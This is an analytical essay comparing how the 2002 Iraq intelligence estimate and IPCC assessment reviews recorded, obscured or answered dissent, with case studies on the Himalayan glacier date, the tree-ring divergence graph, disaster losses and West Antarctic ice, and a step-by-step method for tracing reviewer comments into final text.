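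The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) shows that the agencies preserved the main objections in the classified text. In two paragraphs at the end, the State Department said that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive weapons programme and declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Energy Department's view of the tubes appeared in one bracketed sentence after the majority's view, and more fully further back. The head of Air Force intelligence objected to the claim that Iraq was developing unmanned aircraft mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. He thought the new aircraft's small size suggested it was meant for reconnaissance, though it could carry such weapons. The Senate committee later judged that the Air Force had described the evidence more accurately than the main text did.

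One State Department objection was much harder to find. On page 24 of the estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore, and cited a foreign report about a deal with Niger. The department called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious" on page 84, in an annex on aluminium tubes, where a reader worried about uranium had no obvious reason to look.

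A footnote also can't show how well the agencies had listened to each other. The key judgements attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies", which gave the centrifuge experts no more weight than anyone else. The estimate relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the specialists in conventional ground weapons, who thought the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. The center's analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had never spoken to Energy's analysts about the tubes or read any of their papers. He also didn't know the specifications of the Italian rocket Iraq was copying, which used tubes of the same alloy and size.

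The dissent procedure did not help when every agency made the same mistake. The key judgements state flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", and no agency dissented. The committee found that analysts had too little information to be certain of this, and that they had read ambiguous evidence to fit what they all expected. The agencies had methods for challenging shared assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate, but did not use them. It isn't clear that outside reviewers would have done better, since the belief was also common among foreign intelligence services.

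### What the public was told

In the same month the government issued an unclassified white paper, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified key judgements open with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The white paper drops "We judge that" and states the judgement as fact. It also omits the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of those programmes.

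The white paper also obscured or omitted the dissents. On the nuclear programme, the CIA replaced "most agencies" with "most analysts", so readers could not tell that an entire agency had officially disagreed. It acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not name the Energy Department or give its reasons. It left out the Air Force's argument about the unmanned aircraft. The white paper's account of the tubes was not exactly a lie, but a layperson could not tell how seriously to take the disagreement without knowing who disagreed.

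The *New York Times* had already discussed the dispute on 13 September 2002, but it quoted an administration official who claimed that the best experts, at laboratories like Oak Ridge, supported the CIA. Energy officials, including the head of intelligence at Oak Ridge, later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the vast majority of their scientists did not. Readers would have caught the discrepancy if they could have looked up Energy's dissent.

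Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002, and the invasion began in March 2003. The White House released excerpts of the classified estimate, with the dissents, in July 2003. Outsiders could not compare the estimate with the white paper until then. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words missing from the white paper. The rest of the estimate came out slowly. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that had requested the full text, received 93 pages in June 2004, 79 of them blank.

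In a 2011 report, the Congressional Research Service still presented the public white paper's wording of the opening as what the estimate itself had "maintained".

### The two systems side by side

| | IPCC | National Intelligence Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Registered experts and governments | Intelligence agencies |
| Whose disagreement appears | Reviewers and governments, by name | Agencies, by name, but not individual analysts |
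| Where it appears | Mostly in separate comment files | In the estimate |
| Whether the argument appears | The objection and the authors' reply, often both short | The dissenting agency's case, with no duty on the majority to reply |
| When outsiders learn of it | After the report is final | When the government chooses, if ever |

Policymakers use intelligence estimates but are excluded from the analysis and coordination that produce them. A CIA description of the process counts this exclusion as a protection for the agencies' independence. The IPCC, by contrast, gives the governments that use its reports a say in the text.

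The intelligence system is better for a decision-maker with an hour to read. A senator with access to the classified estimate could see before the vote that the State Department rejected the nuclear judgement, and why. IPCC authors can leave objections they reject out of the report, and a reader looking for competent objections to a sentence usually has to wait for the comment files.

The IPCC's system is better at exposing a weak reply. If the estimate had gone through an IPCC-style review, Energy could have commented that Zippe's rotor walls were 1 mm thick, and the drafters would have had to accept the correction or give a reason for keeping 2.8 mm. Rocket engineers could have commented too. In the actual estimate, the majority could print its theory next to Energy's dissent and leave the reader to choose.

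### How well the case for secrecy holds up

Intelligence agencies have better reasons for secrecy than climate scientists do. A published draft could show a foreign government which of its officials is passing on secrets. Privacy also lets analysts be blunt about policies their own government favours, and lets an agency give up a bad position without having to back down in public. The Congressional Research Service also reports a concern that if agencies' estimates become too prominent in public debate, the agencies will stress evidence for the administration's policy or avoid controversial subjects.

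The need to protect sources explains little of what the white paper left out. The CIA had already told the public about the tubes and the unmanned aircraft. Adding that the Energy Department thought the tubes were for rockets, or that the Air Force thought the aircraft was for reconnaissance, would have revealed almost nothing about how anybody had learned of them. The White House released the dissents nine months later, which supports the same conclusion, but this support is limited because the regime that the sources needed protection from had fallen by then.

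Some of the worst secrecy in this case was between agencies. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA gave its data on the tubes to outside contractors on 16 September 2002, and they endorsed the centrifuge theory the next day without discussing the data with any other agency. The CIA later ran spin tests on the tubes without asking Energy for help. Its analyst explained that they were "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". In January 2003 the CIA reported five tests, including one in which a tube had run at full centrifuge speed for two hours. Energy questioned the report, and in May, after the invasion, the CIA corrected it to say that there had been 31 tests and that the successful run had lasted 65 minutes. The CIA could have shown its work to rival specialists earlier without putting any source at risk, since those specialists already had clearance.

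The effect of privacy on candour is harder to judge from one case. Energy and State spoke up about the tubes in private, and the committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the agencies to exaggerate. Both facts count in favour of privacy. But privacy did not lead anyone to question whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the experiments on whether publication inhibits people are separate evidence.

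There is also little sign that privacy helped people change their minds. The agencies had been arguing about the tubes for almost a year and a half before the estimate, and the CIA kept its theory even after UN nuclear inspectors returned to Iraq and found that the evidence fitted rockets. The schedule may be partly to blame, since the agencies had two days to study the first draft before they met, and they ordinarily have months. The Iraq estimate is also an unusual sample. In a statement reproduced by ProCon, an official who defended it said that people had "dissected" it like no other in the intelligence community's history. They did so because it was wrong. If an agency quietly conceded a point in another estimate and the text came out right, nobody has had much reason to investigate.

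## Tracing an objection from comment to final text

Senate investigators had to rely heavily on interviews to find out how the agencies had handled objections to the Iraq estimate. One person with a web browser can trace an objection to a draft IPCC report through the published files in a day or so. But the files are tedious, and a reader may be tempted to stop at an author response that seems to settle the matter.

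### The method

1. Choose one finding in the final report, preferably a single sentence, and copy it out with its citations.
2. Find the same passage in both drafts and collect every comment on it, including comments on any summary that repeats it.
3. Read the author response to each comment.
4. Compare the two drafts and the final text word by word.
5. Classify the outcome of each request by what happened to the text.
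6. Check the disputed point against the evidence the authors could have used at the time, and then against later evidence.

Collecting the comments on a passage takes some care because its page number can change between drafts. In the Fourth Assessment's chapter on Asia, the section on Himalayan glaciers began on page 54 of the first draft and page 46 of the second. A comment can also have two numbers. An objection by Steve McIntyre is 309-18 in the reviewer's own numbering, but Climate Audit's *Pierrehumbert* (2007) directs readers to 6-1122 in the published table for the chapter. Reviewers sometimes attach a comment to a neighbouring line, so it is safer to read all the comments on that page and the general comments at the top of the file.

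The responses need to be read sceptically. The IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006) opens with Working Group II's instructions to its authors, who had to discuss every substantive comment and record the outcome. For other comments, they could write "Addressed", "Not applicable" or "Text removed", or just put a tick. In practice, the chapter team gave short answers to substantive comments too. In the IPCC's *Expert Review of First Order Draft* (2005), forty consecutive comments on the Asia chapter got the same response, "Modify the text". This reads like a note from the authors to themselves and doesn't show whether they did anything.

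Readers need the drafts to check whether the authors made the changes they said they would. Two of those forty comments objected to the chapter's implication that researchers could assess the future impacts of climate change with "precise accuracy" in some places but not yet in others. Both reviewers said nobody could do that anywhere. The authors wrote "Modify the text" beside both comments, but the second draft, IPCC (2006), still contained "precise accuracy", and two reviewers objected again. Three people had also pointed out that the same paragraph mentioned three constraints but explained only two. The second draft still mentioned three and numbered only two.

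Comparing the drafts with the final text can also reveal material that no reviewer saw. Skeptical Science's *Climategate*, a page that largely defends the climate scientists involved, concedes that neither draft of one Working Group I chapter mentioned a disputed 2004 paper, although the final text discussed and rejected it. The review comments do not address that passage because it was added after the reviewers read the drafts.

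For the fifth step, four classes cover most cases. The examples all come from the Asia chapter.

| Outcome | What the reader finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The authors made the change | A reviewer asked them to delete a sentence about glaciers decaying at "catastrophic" rates, and they did |
| Rejected with a reason | The text stayed, and the response explains why | A reviewer suggested dropping the case studies, and the authors replied that these were important for demonstrating impacts |
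| Rejected without a reason | The text stayed, and the response is blank or merely dismissive | A reviewer asked them to delete a table of glacier data, and they wrote "Irrelevant editorial comment" |
| Promised but not done | The response promises or reports a change that is missing from the final text | A reviewer cited research on growing glaciers, and the authors said they would consider it in the final version |

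A comment that makes two requests needs two classifications, because authors often grant only the easier one. A substantive objection from a competent person counts as suppressed dissent if it is classified as either "rejected without a reason" or "promised but not done". The label doesn't imply a motive, since much suppressed dissent results from laziness or bad English.

Hindsight can mislead at the last step, because a reasonable judgement can turn out wrong and a poorly explained one can turn out right. *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (Strengers, Meyer and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Dutch government agency dealt with this when it examined the regional chapters of the Fourth Assessment's Working Group II volume. The agency kept the word "error" for clear mistakes of fact or citation, and found ten. It also found 21 weaknesses of other kinds. The most common, with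 ten instances, was an expert judgement that may well be correct but whose reasoning an outsider could not follow.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The final Asia chapter, published in 2007, gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by stating that their total area would likely shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

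No reviewer of the first draft raised this. The InterAcademy Council later used the comment tables to reconstruct what had gone wrong, and found that six experts had reviewed the section in that round, none of them critically. One reviewer, from Tajikistan, shared the authors' concern and sent them figures on glaciers in his own country. The reviewer who wanted to drop the case studies worked for the India Meteorological Department. His change would have removed the glacier section and the mistake with it, but he gave no sign of having noticed the mistake.

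The section drew twelve expert comments in the second round. David Saltz, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, pointed out the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, doubted that the very large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the western Himalaya, were shrinking, and named several papers. The authors said that they had been "unable to get hold of the suggested references" and would consider them in the final version. A search by line number would have missed Fowler's comment, because she had attached it to line 22 of the page, below a table, while the disputed claim was in lines 13 to 17.

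The Council's list omits another comment on the same passage. Poh Poh Wong of the National University of Singapore asked for rates of retreat from the Alps or the Arctic to support the claim that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than others. The authors answered "Revised the section", but the final text still said that these glaciers were receding faster than those in any other part of the world.

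The support staff, who had complained about the chapter's lack of references, also pointed out that the glacier section had only one. This time the authors made changes between the second draft and the final text. They cut the "catastrophic" sentence, added "likely" to the sentence about area, and cited a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation group, but they kept the date and the contradiction.

The request for references probably produced the WWF citation, and by the classes above that comment was a success. But the cited source was poor. The journalist Fred Pearce, whom Skeptical Science quotes, traced the date to a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which reported a remark that the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain had made to him by email. Hasnain was talking only about the central and eastern Himalayas, never repeated the prediction in a peer-reviewed journal, and later called it "speculative".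 An author could satisfy the request for a reference without finding any of this out.

The Indian government also commented on the draft of the Summary for Policymakers. It called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" and asked for a supporting reference or a deletion. The authors said they had removed the boxes and shortened the statements, and the date did not appear in the final summary, though it remained in the chapter. The Hindu correctly reported that neither of the two critical comments on the chapter had come from the Indian government or an Indian expert, but someone who read only that sentence would conclude that India had not objected, when the government's objection was in a different file.

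The files also show errors that everybody missed. The glacier section of the second draft opens by giving the glaciers' area as about three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres, far less than the 500,000. Its table lists a retreat of 2,840 metres for the Pindari glacier between 1845 and 1966, or about 23 metres a year, but gives the rate as 135.2. None of the twelve comments mentions either problem, though arithmetic alone would have been enough to find both.

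On 20 January 2010 the leaders of the IPCC (2010) admitted that the authors had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence, and expressed regret. They did not defend the date. IISD (2010), an environmental news service, reported that they stood by the assessment's broader conclusion about widespread loss of ice from glaciers.

The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering Saltz's and Fowler's comments carefully, and the review editors for not ensuring that they did. It also looked up the research Fowler had recommended and found two peer-reviewed articles that were more cautious about the glaciers' disappearance. One of them, by Fowler and a colleague, contrasted thickening glaciers in the Karakoram with widespread decay in the eastern Himalayas. The authors could therefore have seen that the claim was wrong without later evidence. Two years after the inquiry,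 Fujita and Watanabe (2012) wrote in *Preface* that the controversy had exposed major gaps in knowledge about these glaciers, which is another reason to distrust a precise date.

The support unit had warned the chapter team, in bold type, that it had not "properly paid attention to the review comments" and that the chapter had not advanced enough since the first draft. The team replied, "Hopefully addressed this time". It is hard to know what the review editors thought of this, because Working Group II had them sign off their chapters on a form of yes-or-no questions, the IPCC's *Statement by Review Editor* (2008), which leaves little room for reservations. One editor in the group did report being overwhelmed by the number of comments.

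Publishing the comments did not prevent the error. People discovered it by following the citation back to its origin, apparently not through the comments. The comments were useful afterwards because they showed that the IPCC had received good warnings and mishandled them. Without the published comment tables, the IPCC could have said that no reviewer had noticed the error.

### The tree-ring graph

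Keith Briffa, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, and his colleagues estimated past temperatures from tree rings. Their estimates follow thermometer readings reasonably well until about 1960. After that, the estimates fall while the readings rise, a mismatch that researchers call the divergence problem. The Fourth Assessment's chapter on past climates graphed the estimates only up to 1960. Briffa was a lead author of that chapter.

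McIntyre, reviewing the second draft, told the authors to show the series to its end and then discuss the divergence if they needed to. "Don't cover up the divergence by truncating this graphic", he wrote, adding that the IPCC's previous assessment had done the same and had misled readers. The authors rejected the comment. In their response, reproduced in Climate Audit's *IPCC and the Briffa Deletions* (2007), they said they would discuss the divergence but "still considered inappropriate to show recent section of Briffa et al. series".

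If tree rings can fail to register warming now, they might also have failed to register it in the Middle Ages, and the graph would then make medieval temperatures look lower than they were. The usual answer is that the divergence is probably recent and confined to some northern forests, so the earlier part of the series is still sound. Readers can weigh these positions only if they know that the divergence exists.

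McIntyre asked for the missing decades to be shown on the graph or, failing that, at least discussed openly. The authors refused to show them. They called this "inappropriate" in their response but gave no scientific reason. The final chapter does contain the discussion they promised. It describes the divergence and explains that the graph omits the years after 1960 because Briffa's team had left them out of their calibration against thermometers to avoid distorting the earlier estimates. Anyone who read only the response would have classified the comment as "rejected without a reason". Because the report gives the reason a few pages from the graph, this was not suppressed dissent by the definition used here.

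McIntyre still had a reasonable point about the graph itself. People copy graphs without the surrounding text, and adding a dashed line or a short note in the caption would have taken very little effort. He also argued on Climate Audit that climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert had condemned the same practice, "concealing" a "mismatch", in someone else's graph.

The main inquiry began after somebody released thousands of emails from the University of East Anglia without permission in November 2009, including one about a trick to "hide the decline" in a 1999 graph. The university commissioned a review under Muir Russell, a former civil servant, which reported in July 2010. Russell's panel found the graph misleading because its makers had cut the tree-ring data short and spliced in other data without saying so. It did not consider cutting a series short misleading in itself, as long as authors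 made it plain in the caption or text. It was also satisfied that the scientists had discussed the divergence openly in their publications. Briffa's employer had paid for the inquiry, and McIntyre did not accept its findings as final. But the panel's standard seems reasonable, and the Fourth Assessment's chapter meets it, though only in the text.

Some rejections in that file are easier to classify. In comment 6-1115 of the IPCC's *Expert and Government Review Comments on the Second-Order Draft* (2006), a reviewer complained that the chapter cited papers, one of them co-written by Briffa, that had missed the IPCC's deadline for publication. The authors rejected the comment, replying that they had followed the guidelines used for preparing the draft and that the new guidelines posed no problem. An outsider can test that reason by obtaining both sets of guidelines and the papers' publication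 dates.

### The disaster losses

The first chapter of the same Working Group II volume discussed whether climate change was already making weather disasters more expensive. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, had found no upward trend in U.S. hurricane losses after adjusting them for growth in population and wealth. The draft suggested that the very costly hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005 might overturn that result.

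The objection that followed came from another reviewer, though people often describe it as Pielke's. The reviewer thought that the suggestion needed support and asked what Pielke made of it. The authors replied that they believed Pielke agreed that the two seasons could change his conclusion. When Pielke saw the exchange, he said publicly that it misrepresented him and that he held no such view. The final chapter kept the suggestion. It reported that the earlier American studies had found no trend and that they predated the losses of 2004 and 2005.

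Formally, the authors gave a reason for rejecting the comment. It was an unusually good kind of reason because anybody could check it by emailing Pielke. Apparently nobody did, including the review editors. The IPCC didn't publish the exchange until the report was out, so Pielke had no chance to correct a statement about his own opinion before the text was final.

After a newspaper attacked the chapter in January 2010, the IPCC defended its treatment as balanced because the report had stated that one study found a rising trend in adjusted losses and others did not. Strengers and colleagues note that there was much debate over whether this was a real error. Their agency's inquiry could not settle the question because it covered only the regional chapters, which did not include this one.

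Later evidence has mostly favoured Pielke on the trend. The one study that had found a rise was published in full in 2008, and it reported insufficient evidence to link adjusted losses to global temperature. The IPCC's 2012 special report on extreme events said that researchers had not attributed long-term trends in adjusted losses to climate change, though it did not exclude a role. But the response would have been a bad one even if later evidence had supported the chapter, because the reviewer asked what a named, living scientist thought and the chapter authors guessed.

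### West Antarctic ice

Those three complaints were about exaggeration, or about hiding a weakness in the evidence for warming. The dispute over the West Antarctic ice sheet was about whether the IPCC had understated a risk. Much of this ice rests on rock below sea level, and its collapse could raise the oceans by several metres. In 2001 the IPCC's Third Assessment called a major loss of this ice during the twenty-first century very unlikely. Six years later the Fourth Assessment declined to give any such judgement. Its projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica.

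In *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer (2012) used IPCC documents and interviews with participants to investigate how the earlier consensus broke down. They attribute the breakdown partly to new observations, which had made IPCC authors less sure of the ice sheet's future, and partly to how the IPCC had chosen people for the writing groups and how those people worked together. Oppenheimer had already criticised the IPCC in *The Limits of Consensus*, so he was not a neutral observer.

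The comment tables contain some of this dispute. Before the approval meeting, Australia complained in the IPCC's *Government Comments on the Final Draft of the SPM* (Summary for Policymakers) that the draft "remains very weak in its treatment of possible 'abrupt climate change'". It wanted the subject in the summary, possibly under its own heading. However, Australia's comment was about abrupt change in general, not this ice sheet. The file also has no column for author responses, so a reader has to guess from the final summary what the authors thought of the complaint.

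The chapter files would take longer to search than in the other cases. The Third Assessment had a single chapter on sea level, but in the Fourth the IPCC divided the subject among chapters on ice, the oceans and projections, so a reader has to collect comments from at least three tables. Even a perfect search would miss the organisational part of the explanation, which depended on the interviews. Reviewers comment on a draft, and they can't see who was missing from the writing group or who gave way in a meeting.

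The authors explained in the final summary that they left out the ice flow because the published literature did not provide a basis for including it, and they noted that larger rises were possible. The objection was therefore "rejected with a reason". In 2013 the Fifth Assessment included an estimate for ice flow, and put the top of its likely range at 98 centimetres by 2100 under the highest emissions. That figure and the 59 centimetres given in 2007 rest on different scenarios and methods, so the gap between them shows only roughly how much the omission lowered the earlier figure. The later figure also doesn't prove that the authors could have produced a sound estimate in 2007. But a planner who copied 59 centimetres into a flood-defence budget without the explanation would have used a number that was too low.

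### The four cases compared

| Case | Objection | Author response | Outcome | What the review record did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himalayan glaciers | The text contradicted itself, and some glaciers were growing | "Missed to clarify this one"; would consider the references later | One fault admitted but left in, one promise not kept | Did not prevent the error, but let the InterAcademy Council show that reviewers had given warning |
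| Tree-ring graph | Show the data after 1960 and discuss the divergence | Showing them was "inappropriate", but the text would discuss the issue | Graph: rejected, with the reason in the chapter. Discussion: accepted | Did not change the graph, but let outsiders see that the authors had left the data out deliberately |
| Disaster losses | The suggestion needed support, and what did Pielke think? | Pielke was believed to agree | Rejected with a reason that Pielke called false | Did not prevent the misstatement, but let Pielke find it after publication |
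| West Antarctic ice | The summary was weak on abrupt change | None in the published file | Ice flow left out, with a reason in the summary | Preserved one government's complaint; interviews supplied the account of how the authors worked |

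## Checking what the record leaves out

Much of the ice-sheet dispute took place in meetings, so outsiders could follow little of it in the published comments. Even when every entry in a review record is accurate, readers can be misled if they take the record for the whole argument, so it helps to know what such records usually leave out.

### Where reviewers look

The best evidence on coverage comes from Palutikof and colleagues, who studied the reviews of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments, mainly in Working Group II. They divided the main text of each chapter into twenty equal blocks and counted the comments on each. On average, the first quarter of a chapter received 35% of the comments, the first half 61% and the first three quarters 82%. The last quarter received 18%, about half as many as the first.

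The decline in comments persisted when the researchers left out the executive summaries, which open the chapters and which many reviewers read most closely. Their counting rule may exaggerate the decline a little, because they assigned a comment on a long passage to the block where the passage began. Fatigue is a more likely cause, as draft chapters often run to nearly a hundred pages and the researchers suspect that some reviewers give up midway.

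Some of the least-commented pages in the eight chapters the researchers examined are no cause for concern, because they only gave background or continued a long table that reviewers had already commented on. But in the four chapters from the Fifth Assessment, 70% of these pages were ordinary main text. The neglected passages often covered specialised subjects or ones at the edge of the chapter's topic, where few reviewers would have spotted a mistake.

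Controversial subjects, by contrast, draw a disproportionate number of comments. One Fifth Assessment chapter discussed geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). The page and a half on geoengineering in the first draft drew 53 comments, or about 35 a page, compared with an average of 10 a page for the chapter. In the second draft, a single page drew 42. The authors had to answer all of these comments, although geoengineering was not a major focus of the chapter.

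The reviewers were also a narrow group, with at least 80% from developed countries in every working group for which the researchers could count reviewers separately. The share of comments from developed countries varied widely by chapter. It was 24% for the first draft of the Fourth Assessment's Latin America chapter and 94% for the second draft of a chapter on key vulnerabilities.

Who reviews a draft seems to depend partly on who asks for reviews. Working Group III had a Dutch co-chair and 61 Dutch reviewers for the Fourth Assessment. For the Fifth, it had a German co-chair, and the number of Dutch reviewers fell to 21 while the number of German reviewers rose from 30 to 77. Expertise in the two countries is unlikely to have changed that quickly.

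In four chapters of the Fifth Assessment, the working group's own support staff wrote about a quarter of the review comments. They wrote almost half of the 391 comments on the first draft of the Central and South America chapter, and the researchers doubt that it would have had an adequate review without them. Because the staff worked for the people responsible for producing the report, a count of comments overstates outside scrutiny unless it excludes theirs.

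The researchers also tried to judge whether the comments were any good. Two people sorted the comments on those four chapters into ten categories, but they disagreed too often for the results to be reliable. They agreed well enough once they had merged the ten into five:

| Category | Typical comment |
|---|---|
| Science | Questions a claim, or asks for missing evidence or better balance |
| Reference | Suggests a source, or asks for one |
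| Policy | Asks for policy implications, or for proper use of the IPCC's language for uncertainty |
| Style | Asks for clearer wording or a better structure |
| Minor | Corrects a typing error, praises the draft or asks for something the IPCC may not do |

About 70% of the comments fell into the first three categories. The researchers infer that the comments helped the chapters' scientific development. This is reasonable but goes a little beyond the data, because mistaken objections to scientific claims count as "science" along with correct ones. The researchers also did not study the authors' responses, so their figures don't show that the authors used the comments well.

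The fourteen authors concluded overall that the IPCC's review is fit for purpose. Four of them had helped edit the Working Group II reports whose reviews they were assessing. Jean Palutikof had worked on the Fourth Assessment's report, and Christopher Field, Katharine Mach and Michael Mastrandrea on the Fifth's. This overlap matters more for the conclusion than for the counts, because anyone can repeat the counts from the public files.

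### Ninety students and 2,701 pages

Volunteers who choose what to read will leave gaps. *Innovating the IPCC review process*, by van der Veer, Visser and colleagues, describes a Dutch government experiment in assigning chapters instead. After the errors in the Fourth Assessment, the Dutch parliament had passed a motion about restoring the IPCC's credibility. In spring 2013 the government's environmental assessment agency had to review the whole second draft of Working Group II's next report. It had eight weeks for 2,701 pages, and preparation and checking left only about four weeks for reading.

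The agency recruited 90 PhD students and assigned three to each of the 30 chapters. It asked them to trace every statement in the report's summaries that referred to their chapter through the chapter's summary and main text, and to check as many of the cited sources as they had time for. They also looked for plain factual mistakes. The agency offered a "blooper bonus" of 50 euros per person to the team that found the mistake most likely to cause trouble in the press.

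Two senior scientists at the agency checked all 3,155 of the students' comments. They put 1,407 into the official Dutch government review, classed 1,326 as minor and discarded 422 as unsuitable. They judged the review adequate for 25 of the 30 chapters. The students had found at least five factual errors that might have attracted media attention. For the previous assessment, Dutch experts chose what to comment on and sent in 162 comments on about half the chapters.

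Assigning readers clearly improved coverage, but the students were still not experts. They included ten hydrologists but no polar specialists. Each team saw only its own chapter and the report's summaries, so it couldn't check claims that depended on two chapters. The experimenters accept that early-career reviewers cannot by themselves judge whether a chapter has left out a key issue or given it too little weight. It might still take an expert to notice that a chapter had ignored the most important paper in its field.

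More comments did not mean better reviews. The two chapters with the most student comments had weak reviews, while the two that an expert panel judged best had fewer comments than average. The agency was assessing its own project, so its view of what counted as adequate deserves some caution.

The experiment also shows how much comments can be sorted before they enter a review record. The agency sent the 1,326 minor comments to the IPCC informally, outside the government review, so a reader of that review sees fewer than half of the students' comments. Most of the rest were probably typing errors and misunderstandings, but Dutch officials decided which objections to submit formally, and the IPCC's files contain no account of that decision.

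### The approval meeting

When governments meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers, they do much of the work by talking. Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC contributors in confidence for *A Model at its Limits* and report that governments often contest statements about carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, and that when governments ask for a change, they typically want a phrase deleted.

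Scientists can defend the text by invoking the rule that the summary may not contain any statement that lacks a basis in the full report or contradicts its findings. Interviewees, particularly those from Working Group I, thought this rule stopped governments from watering down the text for political reasons. The rule protects well against false additions but much less well against deletions, because removing a sentence doesn't contradict the full report.

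Working Group III's 2014 summary is the usual example. At the approval meeting in Berlin, governments removed figures that grouped countries by income to show where emissions came from. The full report kept the underlying analysis, and anyone can compare the draft summary with the approved one to see what was removed. The comparison doesn't show which governments wanted the figures out, and readers can't assess their arguments because nobody published them. Those governments may have had a fair case, since a reasonable person could dispute grouping countries by income.

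Outsiders depend on what participants choose to tell them about this stage. Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016), who include a co-chair and a vice-chair of that working group, based their observations and recommendations about the IPCC partly on personal experience. Accounts like this are useful, but people who ran a process are less detached from it than outside historians.

Some observers keep their own notes. The Quaker United Nations Office (QUNO) attended the meeting that approved the Sixth Assessment's synthesis report and spoke 24 times in seven days. It later published its remarks alongside the paragraphs they addressed and the responses from the IPCC's chair and authors. This is close to a review record, though it covers only one delegation's remarks. Observers could speak about a sentence only after all the governments had spoken, and according to QUNO, the chair didn't call on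 any observers on the first day until shortly before the close.

A bulletin that summarises IPCC meetings for governments and civil society reported most of QUNO's interventions under the delegation's name. It is the first place to check for why a sentence disappeared, but a summary can't replace a table of every request.

### Arguments inside the author team

The IPCC's published files begin with the first formal draft and include comments only from the formal review rounds. The authors have usually written a "zero-order draft" before then. Palutikof and colleagues describe an informal review of it by experts whom participants in current and past assessments choose, often from among themselves. The people with the best connections to the authors can therefore object early, when the text is easiest to change, without leaving a public record.

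The published record also leaves out the authors' disagreements with each other. Simon Robertson, a lead author of chapter 3 of Working Group III's Sixth Assessment Report, has given an unusually detailed account of one. The chapter relied heavily on integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy use and the climate to calculate ways of cutting emissions. In *An Open Letter*, Robertson (2022) accused the working group's co-chairs, Jim Skea and Priyadarshi Shukla, of concealing how little anyone outside the modelling teams could check.

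By his account, he complained in April 2019 that the models' input data and documentation were missing, and the lead authors who were not modellers never got the data while drafting. He also says that modellers on the team rewrote passages by him and others to soften criticism of the models. In March 2021 he took this complaint to the co-chairs and the IPCC's chairman at the time, and he says nobody replied.

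The US government made a similar complaint as an outside reviewer. Robertson quotes its comment on the second draft that one section had "a rather defensive tone in support of IAMs" (integrated assessment models). Readers can look up that comment in the public file, but not the complaints of the lead author, who had seen the earlier wording and knew who had changed it.

His letter is one side of a bitter quarrel. The modellers might say they corrected mistakes or cut a chapter that was too long, and authors rewrite each other's text all the time. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need the drafts the authors exchanged and a record of who made each change. The IPCC's rule that lead authors must record valid dissenting views should protect someone in Robertson's position, but the colleagues who think a view is wrong also decide whether it is valid.

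### Objections nobody wrote down

An expert who has doubts may simply keep quiet. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* gives some reasons why climate scientists might. An underestimate is less likely to damage a scientist's reputation than an exaggeration, especially when hostile commentators are waiting for a mistake. Scientists whose private views differ from the official text also risk their reputations if they say so. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, in a 2013 paper, called the resulting bias towards caution "erring on the side of least drama". (Brysse's three co-authors, Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, also wrote the study of the West Antarctic dispute, so the two papers are not independent of each other.)

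Bremer and Wagner's interviewees described a more mechanical form of caution. They said that some individual climate models include recent extremes within their range, but the IPCC summarises many models together, which cuts off the most extreme results. Bremer and Wagner also describe a wider attitude of "epistemic conservatism", a preference for findings that are already fairly certain. They call their work a pilot study, and most of the nine people they interviewed were senior men based in Europe, so it shows that the attitude exists but not how common it is.

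A cautious estimate doesn't always mean that experts held back their disagreement. Some extreme results come from bad models, and a group is right to leave them out for that reason. IPCC authors have also overstated a risk, as they did with the date for the loss of Himalayan glaciers. But a reader of the comments can't tell whether an expert agreed with a low estimate or thought it too low and decided it wasn't worth arguing about.

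The only way to find such doubts is to ask. Kent polled his fellow board members about a phrase they had all accepted, and O'Reilly and her co-authors conducted interviews, but both asked after the text was final. It would take little effort to ask each author privately for an estimate before the group discusses one, and to keep the answers.

### Comments that get no real answer

IPCC authors can keep their promise of written responses without saying much. In its comments on the second draft of Robertson's chapter, the German government asked for more detail on how much the models relied on large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air, often with technology that wasn't yet available. It worried that readers would think these methods were ready to use. The response in the IPCC's file is "Noted. The text has been substantially revised in response to reviewer comments."

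That sentence would fit almost any comment on the chapter. A reader can't tell from it whether the authors agreed with Germany or where to look for a change.

Short responses aren't always evasive. In the IPCC's file for chapter 1 of the same report, one reviewer commented on a line with only a smiley face, and the authors replied "Noted", which seems adequate. The same reviewer asked whether so many international goals and agreements might discourage citizens from getting involved. The authors replied "Yes. it can" but didn't say whether they would mention this in the chapter.

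Some bodies take comments without promising to answer them. In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a report on climate change by five scientists it had chosen, and invited the public to comment. It disbanded the group in early September, about when the comment period ended, so no author team remained to reply. The department or the scientists may have responded later, which is worth checking before citing this as a case of unanswered comments. Readers can find objections in public comments, but without responses they can't tell whether the authors had good answers.

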